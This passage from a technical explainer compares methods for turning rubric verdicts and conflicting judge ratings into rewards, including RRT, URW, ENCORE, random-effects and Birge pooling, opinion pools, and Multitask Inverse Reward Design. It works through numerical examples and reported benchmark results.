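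RRT finds the most probable z by balancing the verdicts. With u = z − b, a pass pulls the estimate up by φ(u)/Φ(u) and a failure pulls it down by φ(u)/(1 − Φ(u)), where φ(u) is the height of the normal curve at u and Φ(u) is the area under the curve to the left of u. The starting assumption pulls the estimate back towards zero by z. At z = 0.25 the pulls are as follows.

| | Difficulty | Reply D | Reply E |
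|---|---|---|---|
| States the result correctly | −1 | pass, +0.20 | fail, −1.73 |
| Explains it | 0 | pass, +0.65 | pass, +0.65 |
| Acknowledges the worry | 1 | fail, −0.39 | pass, +1.33 |
| Starting assumption | | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total | | +0.21 | 0.00 |

The pulls on reply E's estimate cancel at 0.25, so that is its reward. The pulls on reply D's estimate still have a positive total at 0.25, so its best estimate is higher, at 0.34. The verdicts on E are more surprising than those on D, and a surprising verdict pulls harder. If a reply has a 10% chance of passing a criterion, a pass pulls on the estimate nine times as strongly as a failure would.

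Which reply ranks higher depends on how difficult the criteria are. If acknowledging the worry were much harder, with b = 3, reply D's reward would be 0.57 and reply E's 0.78. This makes sense for an exam, because a student who solves a very hard problem is probably able and may simply have slipped on the easy one. For a patient it is alarming, because E now wins despite reporting the wrong test result. A criterion's difficulty depends on how often replies pass it, but rubric writers give a correct test result many points because they consider it important. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that points specify how much a criterion should count, whereas RRT measures how much its verdict reveals about a shared quality. They restrict the method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate one target, and suggest several quality scores for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

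They also prove that a reply that passes everything another reply passes, and one thing more, always gets the higher reward, so such a reversal can happen only when each reply passes something the other fails. In a check on real verdicts with every a set to 1, the method never ranked a reply with fewer passes above one with more. It separated 83.3% of the pairs with equal pass counts on medical prompts and 39.3% on science prompts, so in this check it acted as a tie-breaker.

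The ranking depends on the choice of curve. If F is the logistic curve, the sigmoid of the Bradley–Terry model, replies are ranked only by the summed discriminations of the criteria they pass. The difficulty of the criteria has no effect, so replies D and E tie.

### Does one quality predict the verdicts?

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on four sets of prompts with rubrics, and GPT-5.5 judged each criterion. Their baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that compares each reply with others to the same prompt, with summed rubric points as the reward. Using RRT's reward instead raised the share of criteria the model satisfied by 1.7 percentage points on average. On two other models, RRT and the baseline scored about the same (59.2% against 59.4%, and 53.8% against 53.7%). Each condition had only one training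 run, so the 1.7-point gain may partly reflect chance variation between runs.

A more practical benefit is that the judge can evaluate fewer criteria. A verdict is most informative when the chance of passing is near one half, so the system can use that chance to choose which criteria to judge next. With half of the criteria judged, the model trained on RRT's reward came within 0.1 points of the GRPO baseline, for which all criteria were judged.

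Neither result tests whether there is one quality to measure. A better test is to hide one of a reply's verdicts and predict it from the others. The team scored the predictions by ROC-AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen pass a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%.

| Prediction method | All criteria pooled | Within single criteria |
|---|---|---|
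| Average of the reply's other verdicts | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Network's reading of the criterion, ignoring the reply | 74.1% | 50.0% |
| RRT | 79.5% | 65.8% |

The pooled figure combines how well a method predicts which criteria are hard with how well it predicts which replies are good. The network can predict which criteria are hard from their wording alone. The figure within single criteria measures only the second ability, because it compares replies judged on the same criterion. RRT does no better on this figure than a plain average of the other verdicts, so its ten-point lead on the pooled figure comes from better predicting which criteria are hard.

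The 65.8% result means that a reply's other verdicts carry some information about the hidden one, as we would expect if they all measured one quality. But the signal is modest, and a judge's general impression of the reply or a mix of complete and incomplete replies would also produce it.

The correlations support the same conclusion. Across the four datasets, verdicts on two criteria correlated at only 0.04 to 0.12 on average. One fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs, but there was so little dependence that this is not strong support for a single quality. When the team split each rubric at random and ranked the replies by each half, Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was about 0.27 with RRT's reward. Ignoring ties, this means the two halves ordered about 64% of reply pairs the same way. Either each criterion is a very noisy measure of quality,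 in which case the rubric's reward needs a wide margin of error, or the criteria measure several things, and a single number leaves something out.

Near-duplicate criteria cause the opposite problem, making RRT too confident because it counts each one as separate evidence. Independence failed most often for criteria with similar wording, where 14% to 24% of pairs agreed more than the shared quality could explain, compared with the 10% to 12% expected by chance.

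### Contradictory verdicts and the error bar

RRT's formula also gives an error bar. The range of plausible qualities is narrower when the log of the probability curves downward more sharply at its peak, and the standard error is approximately one over the square root of that curvature. One might expect reply E, which fails the easy criterion and passes the hard one, to get a wider error bar than reply D.

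With the logistic curve it doesn't. The slope at z is then Σ aⱼ(Gⱼ − Pⱼ) − z, where Gⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure and Pⱼ is the chance of passing. Differentiating once more gives a curvature of

Σ aⱼ² Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) + 1.

At a given z, the standard error depends on which criteria the judge applied, not on which ones the reply passed. Replies D and E both come out at 0.30 with a standard error of 0.78.

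With the normal curve, the verdicts do affect the standard error, but in the wrong direction. Reply D gets 0.34 with a standard error of 0.66, and reply E gets 0.25 with a standard error of 0.56. E's standard error is smaller because its two surprising verdicts pull the estimate strongly in opposite directions, which holds it in place. A developer who relied on the standard error alone would conclude that the estimate for E is more reliable than the one for D.

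This follows from the model's assumption that a single quality, z, produced all the verdicts. The error bar covers only uncertainty about the value of z. Uncertainty about whether any single z fits the pattern of verdicts needs a separate measure.

Educational testing has such measures, called person-fit statistics. They flag students whose answers don't fit their estimated ability, perhaps because they copied the hard answers or misread the easy questions. A common one, the outfit statistic, squares the gap between each question's result and its predicted probability P, divides that by the variance P(1 − P), and averages over the questions. Its expected value is about 1 if the model is right. At their estimated qualities, reply D scores 0.34 and reply E scores 4.2.

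A reply of D's estimated quality would show D's pattern about 43% of the time, while one of E's estimated quality would show E's pattern about 1.4% of the time. Odd patterns occur by chance, so three criteria are too few for a firm conclusion, but thirty would be enough. A reward model could report the fit next to the score and its error. A poor fit might come from a wrong verdict, a wrong difficulty, or a reply that is good in one respect and bad in another, and the fit alone wouldn't show which.

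Person fit also misses a bias that affects every criterion alike. If a judge is lenient towards long replies, they pass slightly more often on every criterion, just as better replies would. Yazdani and colleagues flipped some of a judge's verdicts and measured how closely the resulting training signal matched the original. When the errors fell on 30% of the criteria, RRT's signal matched better than a simple pass rate in all 19 settings, by 5.1 points on average. When the altered judge favoured long replies, RRT did worse than the pass rate in all 19, by 1.2 points.

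### Weighting a verdict by how stable it is

RRT learns how informative a criterion is in general. The judge may also be more certain of some verdicts than others, but a pass or fail doesn't show this. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this certainty with a method called Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting (URW), which asks the judge the same question in six wordings. The majority answer becomes the verdict, and the more the six answers agree, the more weight the verdict gets.

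They turn agreement into a weight using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that ranks a new case among earlier cases with known labels. Their calibration set holds about 2,000 verdicts from 200 prompts, each with a correct label. The error score is sᵢ = |v̂ᵢ − vᵢ*|, where v̂ᵢ is the share of the six answers that are passes and vᵢ* is the correct label (1 or 0). The score is 0 when all six answers are right and 1 when all six are wrong.

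For a new verdict nobody knows the correct label, so URW calculates the error score as if the majority answer u were right. The raw weight is the share of cases, counting the new one, with an error score at least as large:

w = (1 + number of calibration cases with sᵢ ≥ |v̂ − u|) / (n + 1),

where n is the size of the calibration set. Statisticians call this number a conformal p-value. URW then divides each weight by the total for the rubric, so that the weights add up to 1.

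Suppose there are n = 1,999 calibration cases, and at least one wording gave the wrong answer in 399 of them. If all six answers on a new criterion agree, |v̂ − u| is 0, every calibration case counts, and the weight is 2,000/2,000 = 1. If one answer differs, |v̂ − u| is 1/6, only the 399 cases count, and the weight falls to 400/2,000 = 0.2.

Pan and colleagues prove that, for every α between 0 and 1,

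P(w ≤ α and the majority answer is correct) ≤ α.

For example, the chance that a verdict is correct and still gets a raw weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10%. The proof assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption is less likely to hold during reinforcement learning, because the chatbot's replies drift away from the ones in the calibration set. Pan and colleagues suggest recalibrating periodically.

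The guarantee protects correct verdicts from low weights but doesn't ensure that wrong ones get them, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The formula gives a unanimous verdict a raw weight of 1 even if all six answers are wrong. For example, a judge that consistently mistakes a plain style for unkindness would give the same answer to every wording, so URW would give its wrong verdict a raw weight of 1.

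The method did well when Pan and colleagues used it to choose between two replies on five benchmarks with known human preferences. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with equal weights and then with URW.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge | Qwen 3.8 Max as judge | GLM 5.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 78.0 → 80.2 | 79.1 → 81.9 | 80.3 → 81.8 |
| ResearchQA | 63.3 → 69.8 | 60.9 → 69.2 | 63.0 → 68.0 |
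| RM-Bench | 72.9 → 79.2 | 74.4 → 78.6 | 73.1 → 75.7 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 76.6 → 81.0 | 78.2 → 81.0 | 76.0 → 78.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 62.5 → 75.9 | 67.9 → 72.1 | 73.0 → 76.9 |

URW beat equal weights in all fifteen comparisons, and it beat four other ways of using the judge's uncertainty. The ResearchQA figures come from only 169 pairs, so a difference of a few points there means little by itself. Part of the gain over equal weights may come from breaking ties. Equal weights on a handful of pass-or-fail criteria often give both replies the same score, which counts as half right, and unequal weights break most of those ties.

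Taking the majority of six answers while keeping equal weights helped much less, and on RubricBench it made two of the three judges slightly worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from the weights. They also helped in training, where Qwen 3 8B, a small model, won 76.5% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark with URW and 61.9% with equal weights.

However, weighting can't make up for a bad rubric. When the team replaced RubricBench's human rubrics with ones written by a language model, accuracy with equal weights fell to between 50% and 56%, and URW added little more than a percentage point.

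### Weighting a rule by how spread out its scores are

A less compute-intensive approach uses only the scores a criterion has already produced. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had an LLM judge, Llama3-70B-Instruct, rate replies from two safety datasets on ten rules, such as avoiding toxic language or respecting privacy. It then calculated the entropy of each rule's scores, H = −Σ p log p, where p is how often each score occurs. Entropy is zero if every reply gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common.

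Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the reply that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other. ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to

e^(−Hₖ/τ),

with τ set to 2. A larger τ would make the weights more equal.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that a rule with evenly spread scores resembles random guessing. They support this with a proof that, under the Bradley–Terry loss, a rule's contributions to the gradient cancel out over many comparisons if its scores are no higher for preferred replies than for rejected ones. A weight that starts near zero then stays there, so the rule would have little effect anyway.

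The proof holds for rules that guess, but entropy alone can't show which rules are guessing. A rule could use eleven scores from 0 to 1 equally often and always score the better reply higher. Its entropy would be the maximum, log 11 or about 2.4, so ENCORE would give it a weight of 0.30 relative to a weight of 1 for a rule that gives every reply the same score. In an earlier version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reply that a capable judge would rarely give constant scores, and that if it did, all the replies might satisfy the rule. A constant score also does no direct harm, because it adds the same amount to both replies. The real risk is that ENCORE gives too little weight to a rule that makes fine but accurate distinctions.

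On the safety part of RewardBench, ENCORE chose the right reply 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a trained network. With a different underlying model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights scored 77.7%. Most of the gain in the first comparison came from one of the five tasks, which uses questions a chatbot should decline. Accuracy on that task rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. So the entropy pattern is useful for these safety rules, though the theory gives no reason to expect it for criteria in general.

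### Judging the judges by their agreement

URW needs correct labels for its calibration set, and Li and colleagues needed human preferences to find their pattern. Weak supervision methods estimate each judge's accuracy without labels, using how often the judges agree with each other.

With three judges and pass-or-fail verdicts, the calculation is short. Let cᵢⱼ be the share of cases on which judges i and j agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent and equally likely for passes and failures, then cᵢⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1), where p is a judge's accuracy. Three judges give three such equations, and solving them for the first judge gives

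(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

For example, if three judges are each right 80% of the time, each pair agrees on 68% of cases. Each c is then 0.36, and the formula returns the correct accuracy of 0.8, assuming the judges do better than chance.

If the judges share errors, the formula overestimates their accuracy, because it counts agreement on a mistake the same as agreement on the right answer. Suppose they are still right 80% of the time but tend to fail on the same cases, so that each pair agrees on 90% of them. Each c is then 0.8, and the estimated accuracy is about 95%.

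LLM judges do share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When Jev, one of the decision models, was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to fail in different places.

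On graded criteria, the judges also agreed more with each other than with human labels. On essays by language learners, for instance, four judges had an agreement of 0.38 with each other and 0.18 with the labels, where 1 is perfect. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels, or a shared tendency among the judges to mark low, could produce this gap. Even so, a system that inferred accuracy from agreement among judges would overrate these judges.

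### Reliability is not importance

RRT, URW and ENCORE all give more weight to verdicts with a clearer signal. This is correct if the criteria measure one quality, just as a doctor should rely more on the better of two thermometers. But if accuracy and kindness are separate ingredients of a good reply, how much kindness matters doesn't depend on how reliably a judge can assess it.

Suppose one reply passes accuracy and fails kindness, and another does the reverse. For both replies, all six wordings give the same result on accuracy, but one of the six gives a different result on kindness. With the raw weights from the earlier example, 1 and 0.2, URW gives the accurate reply 1/1.2 = 0.83 and the kind reply 0.2/1.2 = 0.17. Accuracy therefore counts five times as much as kindness, though nobody decided that it should. Equal weights would give both replies 0.5.

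The bias is systematic because easily checked criteria tend to be of one kind. Pan and colleagues write that format checks are typically clear-cut, while tone, helpfulness and content quality are often subjective and harder to judge, and they give this as the reason for their method. With equal weights, an unreliable verdict on tone can decide a close comparison even though it doesn't reflect a considered view about tone.

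In their example, a person is anxious about a job interview. One reply is warm and practical, and the other gives correct steps in a curt, dismissive way. People prefer the warm reply, but the judge wrongly credits the curt one with an empathetic tone, so the curt reply wins by meeting four of the five criteria to the warm reply's three. Giving the doubtful verdict less weight shrinks that lead. But if the other four criteria keep equal weights, the warm reply can at best tie, because each reply meets three of them. The warm reply can win only if the judge assesses its tone correctly and tone counts toward the score.

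The best argument for these weights is that they agree better with human preferences. If the weights neglected something people care about, accuracy should have fallen. But the four benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting neglect of tone, so a method that gave little weight to kindness could do well on all of them. Pan and colleagues describe RubricBench as containing misleading surface cues, RM-Bench as testing resistance to bias from style, and the RewardBench 2 subset as testing precise instruction-following. ResearchQA consists of scholarly answers.

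ENCORE's rules contain a similar case. In the 2025 version, rule 8 is that a reply "should condemn violence". Li and colleagues single it out for its notably high entropy, so it gets a lower weight than most. The high entropy may come from the wording, since it is unclear how to score a harmless reply that never mentions violence. If so, the remedy is to reword the rule, because a low weight would leave violence with little influence on the reward.

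Reliability still matters when the criteria are ingredients. Suppose accuracy and kindness matter equally and replies average 5 on each, but real differences between replies account for 90% of the variance in accuracy ratings and only 40% in kindness ratings. The best estimate of a true score is the rating moved towards the average in proportion to the noise. Reply A, rated 8 for accuracy and 2 for kindness, gets 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7 for accuracy and 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.8 for kindness, an average of 5.75. Reply B, rated 5 on both, stays at 5.

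Kindness keeps its full weight of one half here, and the error bar includes the noise in its measurement. If true scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the errors are independent, reply A's lead of 0.75 has a standard error of about 1.2, which makes it too uncertain to justify naming a winner. Now suppose ten independent raters assess each reply's kindness, and their averages are again 2 and 5. The average of ten such ratings is about 87% reliable, which lowers reply A's estimated kindness to 2.4. Its lead shrinks to 0.05, because nearly all of the original lead came from measuring kindness poorly.

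## What should happen to the uncertainty when two signals contradict each other?

If one judge rates a reply 8 and another rates it 2, the disagreement should make us less sure how good the reply is, but the standard method for combining two measurements makes the estimate more certain.

Suppose reply A's 8 and 2 are measurements of one quality, each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. This is doubtful for accuracy and kindness but natural for two judges who rate the same criterion. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods, meaning the probability of each measurement given every possible value of the quality. With no prior preference among values, the result is a bell curve with

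mean = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the measurements and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. Reply A gets a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Reply B, with two ratings of 5, gets exactly the same result. The variance depends only on the stated errors, so the gap between the ratings can't affect it. The 95% range for reply A runs from 3.6 to 6.4 and includes neither rating.

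The calculation is correct if its assumptions hold, but reply A is strong evidence that they don't. With errors of this size, two ratings of the same quality would differ by 6 or more about once in 45,000 replies. Either a judge is less accurate than the developer assumed or the judges are measuring different things, and the formula has no term for either possibility.

### Adding the missing variance

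Scientists often have to combine measurements that differ by more than their stated errors allow. Physicists commonly widen the error bars by a factor called the Birge ratio, which Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, write as

R = √(χ² / (n − 1)).

Here n is the number of measurements, and χ² is the sum of their squared distances from the weighted mean, each divided by that measurement's variance. Both of reply A's ratings are 3 points from the mean, so χ² is 9 + 9 = 18 and R is 4.24. Multiplying the standard deviation of 0.71 by 4.24 gives 3.

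Medical researchers generally use random-effects pooling, which gives each source a true value of its own. These values vary around a common mean with variance τ², and measurement error comes on top. For two studies, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, give the usual estimate, named after DerSimonian and Laird:

τ² = ((x₁ − x₂)² − σ₁² − σ₂²) / 2, or zero if this is negative.

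For reply A, τ² is (36 − 1 − 1)/2 = 17. Each rating then has a variance of 18 and their average has a variance of 9, so the standard deviation is again 3.

The two methods agree here only because both ratings are equally precise. If the 8 had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the 2 still had 1, the Birge ratio would give 6.8 with a standard deviation of 2.4, while random-effects pooling would give 5.1 with a standard deviation of 3.0. The Birge ratio assumes that all sources understated their errors by the same factor, so the more precise rating keeps its larger weight. Random-effects pooling adds the same variance to every source, and an extra variance of 17 gives the two ratings nearly equal weight.

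The methods also differ in what the error bar describes. The Birge ratio assumes a single true value. *An improved statistical treatment for radioassay-based background projection incorporating part-to-part variation* (2026) describes researchers applying it to the radioactivity of supposedly identical detector parts, which may differ from part to part. In random-effects pooling, the 5 is the average of a population of sources. That makes sense for two judges drawn from a larger pool, but not for accuracy and kindness, which aren't a random sample of criteria.

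*Bayesian model selection* (Bodnar and Eriksson, 2021) summarises earlier simulations of how random-effects pooling and the Birge method perform when their assumptions fail. Random-effects pooling was safer. Its 95% ranges still contained the true mean about 95% of the time when the Birge assumption was correct, whereas the Birge ranges were unreliable when the random-effects assumption was correct. But the safer method isn't always the one that fits the data better. The paper's own comparison favoured the Birge assumption for measurements of Newton's gravitational constant.

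### Why two sources are too few

Both repairs estimate the missing variance from a single gap, which gives them very little information. In simulations by Friede and colleagues, the estimate of τ, the square root of the extra variance, was zero in 29% of pairs of studies even when the true τ was 2.5 times each study's standard error. The estimate was positive in 32% of pairs when there was no extra variance. If the extra variance for replies like A were 17, two judges would still agree closely enough to produce an estimate of zero about 19% of the time.

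A confidence interval that allows for this is too wide to be useful. With only two sources, the Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman method replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 12.7, so the interval for reply A's quality would run from −33 to 43 on a ten-point scale. Friede and colleagues recommend putting a prior on τ, based on how much similar studies usually differ.

Pawel, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis*, test a method that doesn't estimate τ. For each candidate value of the quality, it calculates a p-value from each source, adds the two, and keeps the candidate if the sum isn't extreme. The resulting 95% interval is 1.2 to 8.8 for reply A and 3.8 to 6.2 for reply B. The interval contained both studies' estimates in all 1,226 pairs of medical studies that Pawel and colleagues examined. When two studies differ too much, the German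 institute that supplied the data usually leaves out the pooled result and shows each study separately. A reward model could likewise report each signal separately, without a combined score, when its signals conflict about an output.

Unlike a medical reviewer with two studies, the developer of a reward model may have thousands of replies with two ratings each, enough to estimate τ² well. But if the developer uses one τ² for every reply, the error bar will be realistic on average but will again be the same whether or not the judges agree. With a τ² of 3, for example, replies A and B would both get a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.4.

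### When one source may simply be wrong

Even with a standard deviation of 3, a single bell curve makes 5 the most likely value for reply A, although neither judge gave a rating near 5. If one judge is right and the other wrong, a mixture that gives each judge's curve a weight of one half is better. This mixture has a mean of 5, a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16, but its peaks are at 2 and 8.

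| Combination for reply A | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that the quality is between 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied likelihoods | 5 | 0.71 | 84% |
| Birge ratio or random effects | 5 | 3 | 26% |
| Equal mixture | 5 | 3.16 | 2% |

The last two rows have almost the same mean and standard deviation but would support different decisions by the hospital. Random-effects pooling makes it fairly likely that reply A is mediocre, while the mixture nearly rules this out. Trassinelli and Maxton point out that, by symmetry, any weighted average of two equally precise measurements must be their midpoint. They recommend reporting the whole distribution in such cases.

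The mixture assumes that one of the judges is right, so it fits when each weight is read as the probability that its judge is the right one. Applied to every reply, it has the opposite fault to multiplication, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty when the judges agree. Two ratings of 5 would give a standard deviation of 1, the same as one rating alone.

A model that allows for a source occasionally being useless works well in both situations. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, a 2019 guide to borrowing evidence from earlier clinical trials, mixes the prior built from those trials with a vague one. The weight on the vague prior is the probability that the earlier trials aren't relevant. Suppose each judge similarly has a 10% chance of giving a rating that is unrelated to the reply's quality and equally likely to fall anywhere from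 0 to 10. The posterior probabilities are then as follows.

| | Reply A (8 and 2) | Reply B (5 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both ratings are informative | 0.2% | 92% |
| Only one rating is informative | 94% (47% for each judge) | 7% |
| Neither is informative | 5% | 0.4% |

Reply B gets a narrow curve around 5, and reply A gets two peaks. Lowering the 10% chance to 1% would matter little for reply A, since each judge would still have a probability of 49%.

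Statisticians often achieve a similar effect with heavy-tailed curves, which make large errors less improbable than a normal curve does. The aim, according to *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021), is to get nearly the same answer as before when the sources agree. Trassinelli and Maxton's heavy-tailed method treats each stated error as a lower bound on the true one. They apply it to the 1998 measurements of the gravitational constant, in which one very precise result differed sharply from the rest. The standard average moved towards that result, which later turned out to contain a large systematic error, while the heavy-tailed average stayed close to today's value. The majority can expose an outlier in this way when there are many sources, but with only two, the calculation can show that something is wrong without showing which source is at fault.

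### Averaging opinions or multiplying them

Statisticians use the term opinion pooling for combining several people's probability distributions. A linear pool averages the distributions, so for reply A it is the equal mixture. A logarithmic pool raises each distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so the probabilities add up to 1. With weights of one half, reply A gets a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. This avoids counting the same evidence twice, but as with plain multiplication, the disagreement does not widen the curve.

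*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each rule gives the correct probability for a yes-or-no question. Averaging is correct if only one of the sources applies to the case and nobody knows which. Multiplying the odds is correct if the sources have independent evidence, are well calibrated and started from even odds. The equal-weight logarithmic pool is correct if both sources are repeating the same evidence. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55, multiplying the odds gives 0.63 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.57. All three lead to the same yes-or-no decision, so a benchmark that counts only correct decisions can't show which rule fits the sources.

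If one judge gives reply A a 90% chance of being better than reply B and another gives it 10%, all three rules return 50%. This hides the conflict, just as a Bradley–Terry prediction of 0.5 does, so a reward model has to report the conflict separately.

The linear and logarithmic pools give different results when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose one judge assigns a reply a 90% probability of being good, 10% of being mediocre and 0% of being bad, while another assigns 0% to good, 10% to mediocre and 90% to bad. The logarithmic pool assigns 100% to mediocre, which both judges thought unlikely. The linear pool assigns 45% to good, 10% to mediocre and 45% to bad.

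In a logarithmic pool, a source can veto an answer by giving it zero probability. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that no source has a veto in a linear pool. Vetoes are useful when they rest on real knowledge. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is hiding under one of three beds, and two experts have each checked a different bed and found nothing. The logarithmic pool gives the third bed a 94.6% chance, but the linear pool gives it only 49.98%. Which rule is better therefore depends on whether the sources have complementary evidence or one of them is mistaken.

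*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that with linear pooling, updating each expert on new data before pooling gives a different result from pooling first. Suppose a third judge also rates reply A 8. If the developer has already pooled the first two judges, the new rating is about 8,000 times more probable under the curve at 8 than under the curve at 2, so nearly all the weight moves to 8. If the developer instead updates each judge's curve on the new rating before pooling, the result has one peak at 8 and another at 5. Pooling first makes more sense if one judge was wrong, because the developer can then use the new rating to tell which. Logarithmic pooling gives the same result in either order, but its result can change depending on whether two answers are merged into one category before or after pooling, and no formula avoids both problems.

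### Two reward functions that can't both be right

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) poses the same problem for whole reward functions. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A system that learns from her words becomes confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices becomes confident that she prefers cake. At least one of them is wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods gives every possible reward a very low probability, and rescaling those probabilities is likely to produce a meaningless result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the system to fall back on a broader distribution over reward functions.

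An earlier paper from the same group, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), handled such conflicts by adding two rewards together. The robot inferred one reward from the state of a room, where an unbroken vase, for instance, suggests that people have been taking care not to break it. The other reward came from the robot's designer, and the researchers tuned the relative weight of the two. The inferred reward tends to favour leaving things as they are, while the designer's reward tends to favour change. Shah and colleagues suggested that the robot should perhaps tell the human about a conflict and ask what to do, rather than combine the rewards.

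How broad the new distribution should be depends on its use. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that the system keeps acting while it learns more about the true reward, and that it should avoid steps that would make any plausible goal unreachable. They also assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the price and length of a flight. They set out four desiderata:

- The distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, because a source may be right about some features and wrong about others.
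- It should include all trade-offs between features that lie between those of the two sources.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- The behaviour that each source recommends should come up about equally often.

A choice of flights shows why the trade-offs matter. An assistant can book Alice a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6, or a one-hour flight for $9. Alice has asked for the shortest flight, which the assistant represents as weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

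| Flight | Reward from her request | Reward from her past bookings | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, nine hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, five hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, two hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, one hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

Alice's request favours the $9 flight and her past bookings favour the $1 flight. Their average favours the $2 flight, but it is a single reward function, so it doesn't express any uncertainty. The $1 flight is best if an hour is worth less than 25 cents to Alice, the $2 flight up to $1.33, the $6 flight up to $3, and the $9 flight above that. Her request implies that an hour is worth $9 to her, and her bookings imply 11 cents. The true value could be anywhere in between, so any of the four flights could be right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant ask Alice before it books.

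### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the two rewards lead to, not the rewards themselves. It produces one possible reward function in three steps:

1. Draw a mixing proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours. Each simulated agent follows the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise.
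3. Find a single reward function that would make an agent behave, on average, like the whole set. This step is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward.

Repeating these steps with new values of b gives a distribution over reward functions.

In the flight example, a b of 0.7 might produce seven bookings of the $9 flight and three of the $1 flight. These bookings average $6.60 and 3.4 hours, and the inferred reward has to reproduce both averages. In general, the average features under any inferred reward lie on the straight line between those of the two original rewards.

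The true reward is also a weighted sum of features, so its value along that line is lowest at one of the two ends. An agent that follows any reward from the distribution will therefore do at least as well, on average, as one that follows the worse of the two original rewards. This worst-case guarantee assumes that the agent acts in the same environment as the simulated agents and with the same slight randomness.

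The flights also show a weakness of matching behaviour. Price plus hours comes to 10 for both the $9 flight and the $1 flight, but only to 7 or 8 for the two in between. An agent that often booked the middle flights couldn't match the averages, so an agent following MIRD's rewards will almost never book them. To produce an even split between the two extremes, a reward must put positive weights on price and hours, as if Alice enjoyed paying and waiting. Such a reward reproduces the intended behaviour for these four flights, but if the airline added one that cost $9 and took nine hours, the agent would book that one.

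A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", deals with part of this problem. In the second step, it simulates agents that take each weight from either source. For the flights, this adds agents with weights of −1 and −1 or −9 and −9, and both book the $2 flight. The number of combinations doubles with each feature on which the sources differ, so ten such features give 1,024 combinations.

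Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared both versions with simpler methods, including adding the rewards and multiplying Gaussian likelihoods.

| Method | Includes every combination of weights | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Keeps behaviour the sources agree on | Balances the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | no | no | if they agree on all of it | no |
| Gaussian | yes | yes | no | no |
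| MIRD | no | no | yes, feature by feature | yes |
| MIRD-IF | yes | yes | if every combination of weights leads to it | yes |

### Cake, toast or pasta

The methods were tested in a small grid world with a kitchen, where an agent can irreversibly turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. Before each action, the agent considers how much it would reduce the agent's ability to satisfy the rewards in the distribution.

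In one test, the first reward gave 3 points for cake and the second gave 3 for toast, while both gave 1 for pasta. If both 3s are mistakes, pasta is the best meal, so a cautious agent should not turn the flour into dough. The agents using MIRD-IF and the Gaussian method left the flour as it was. The agent using MIRD made dough, because neither of the original rewards leads to pasta.

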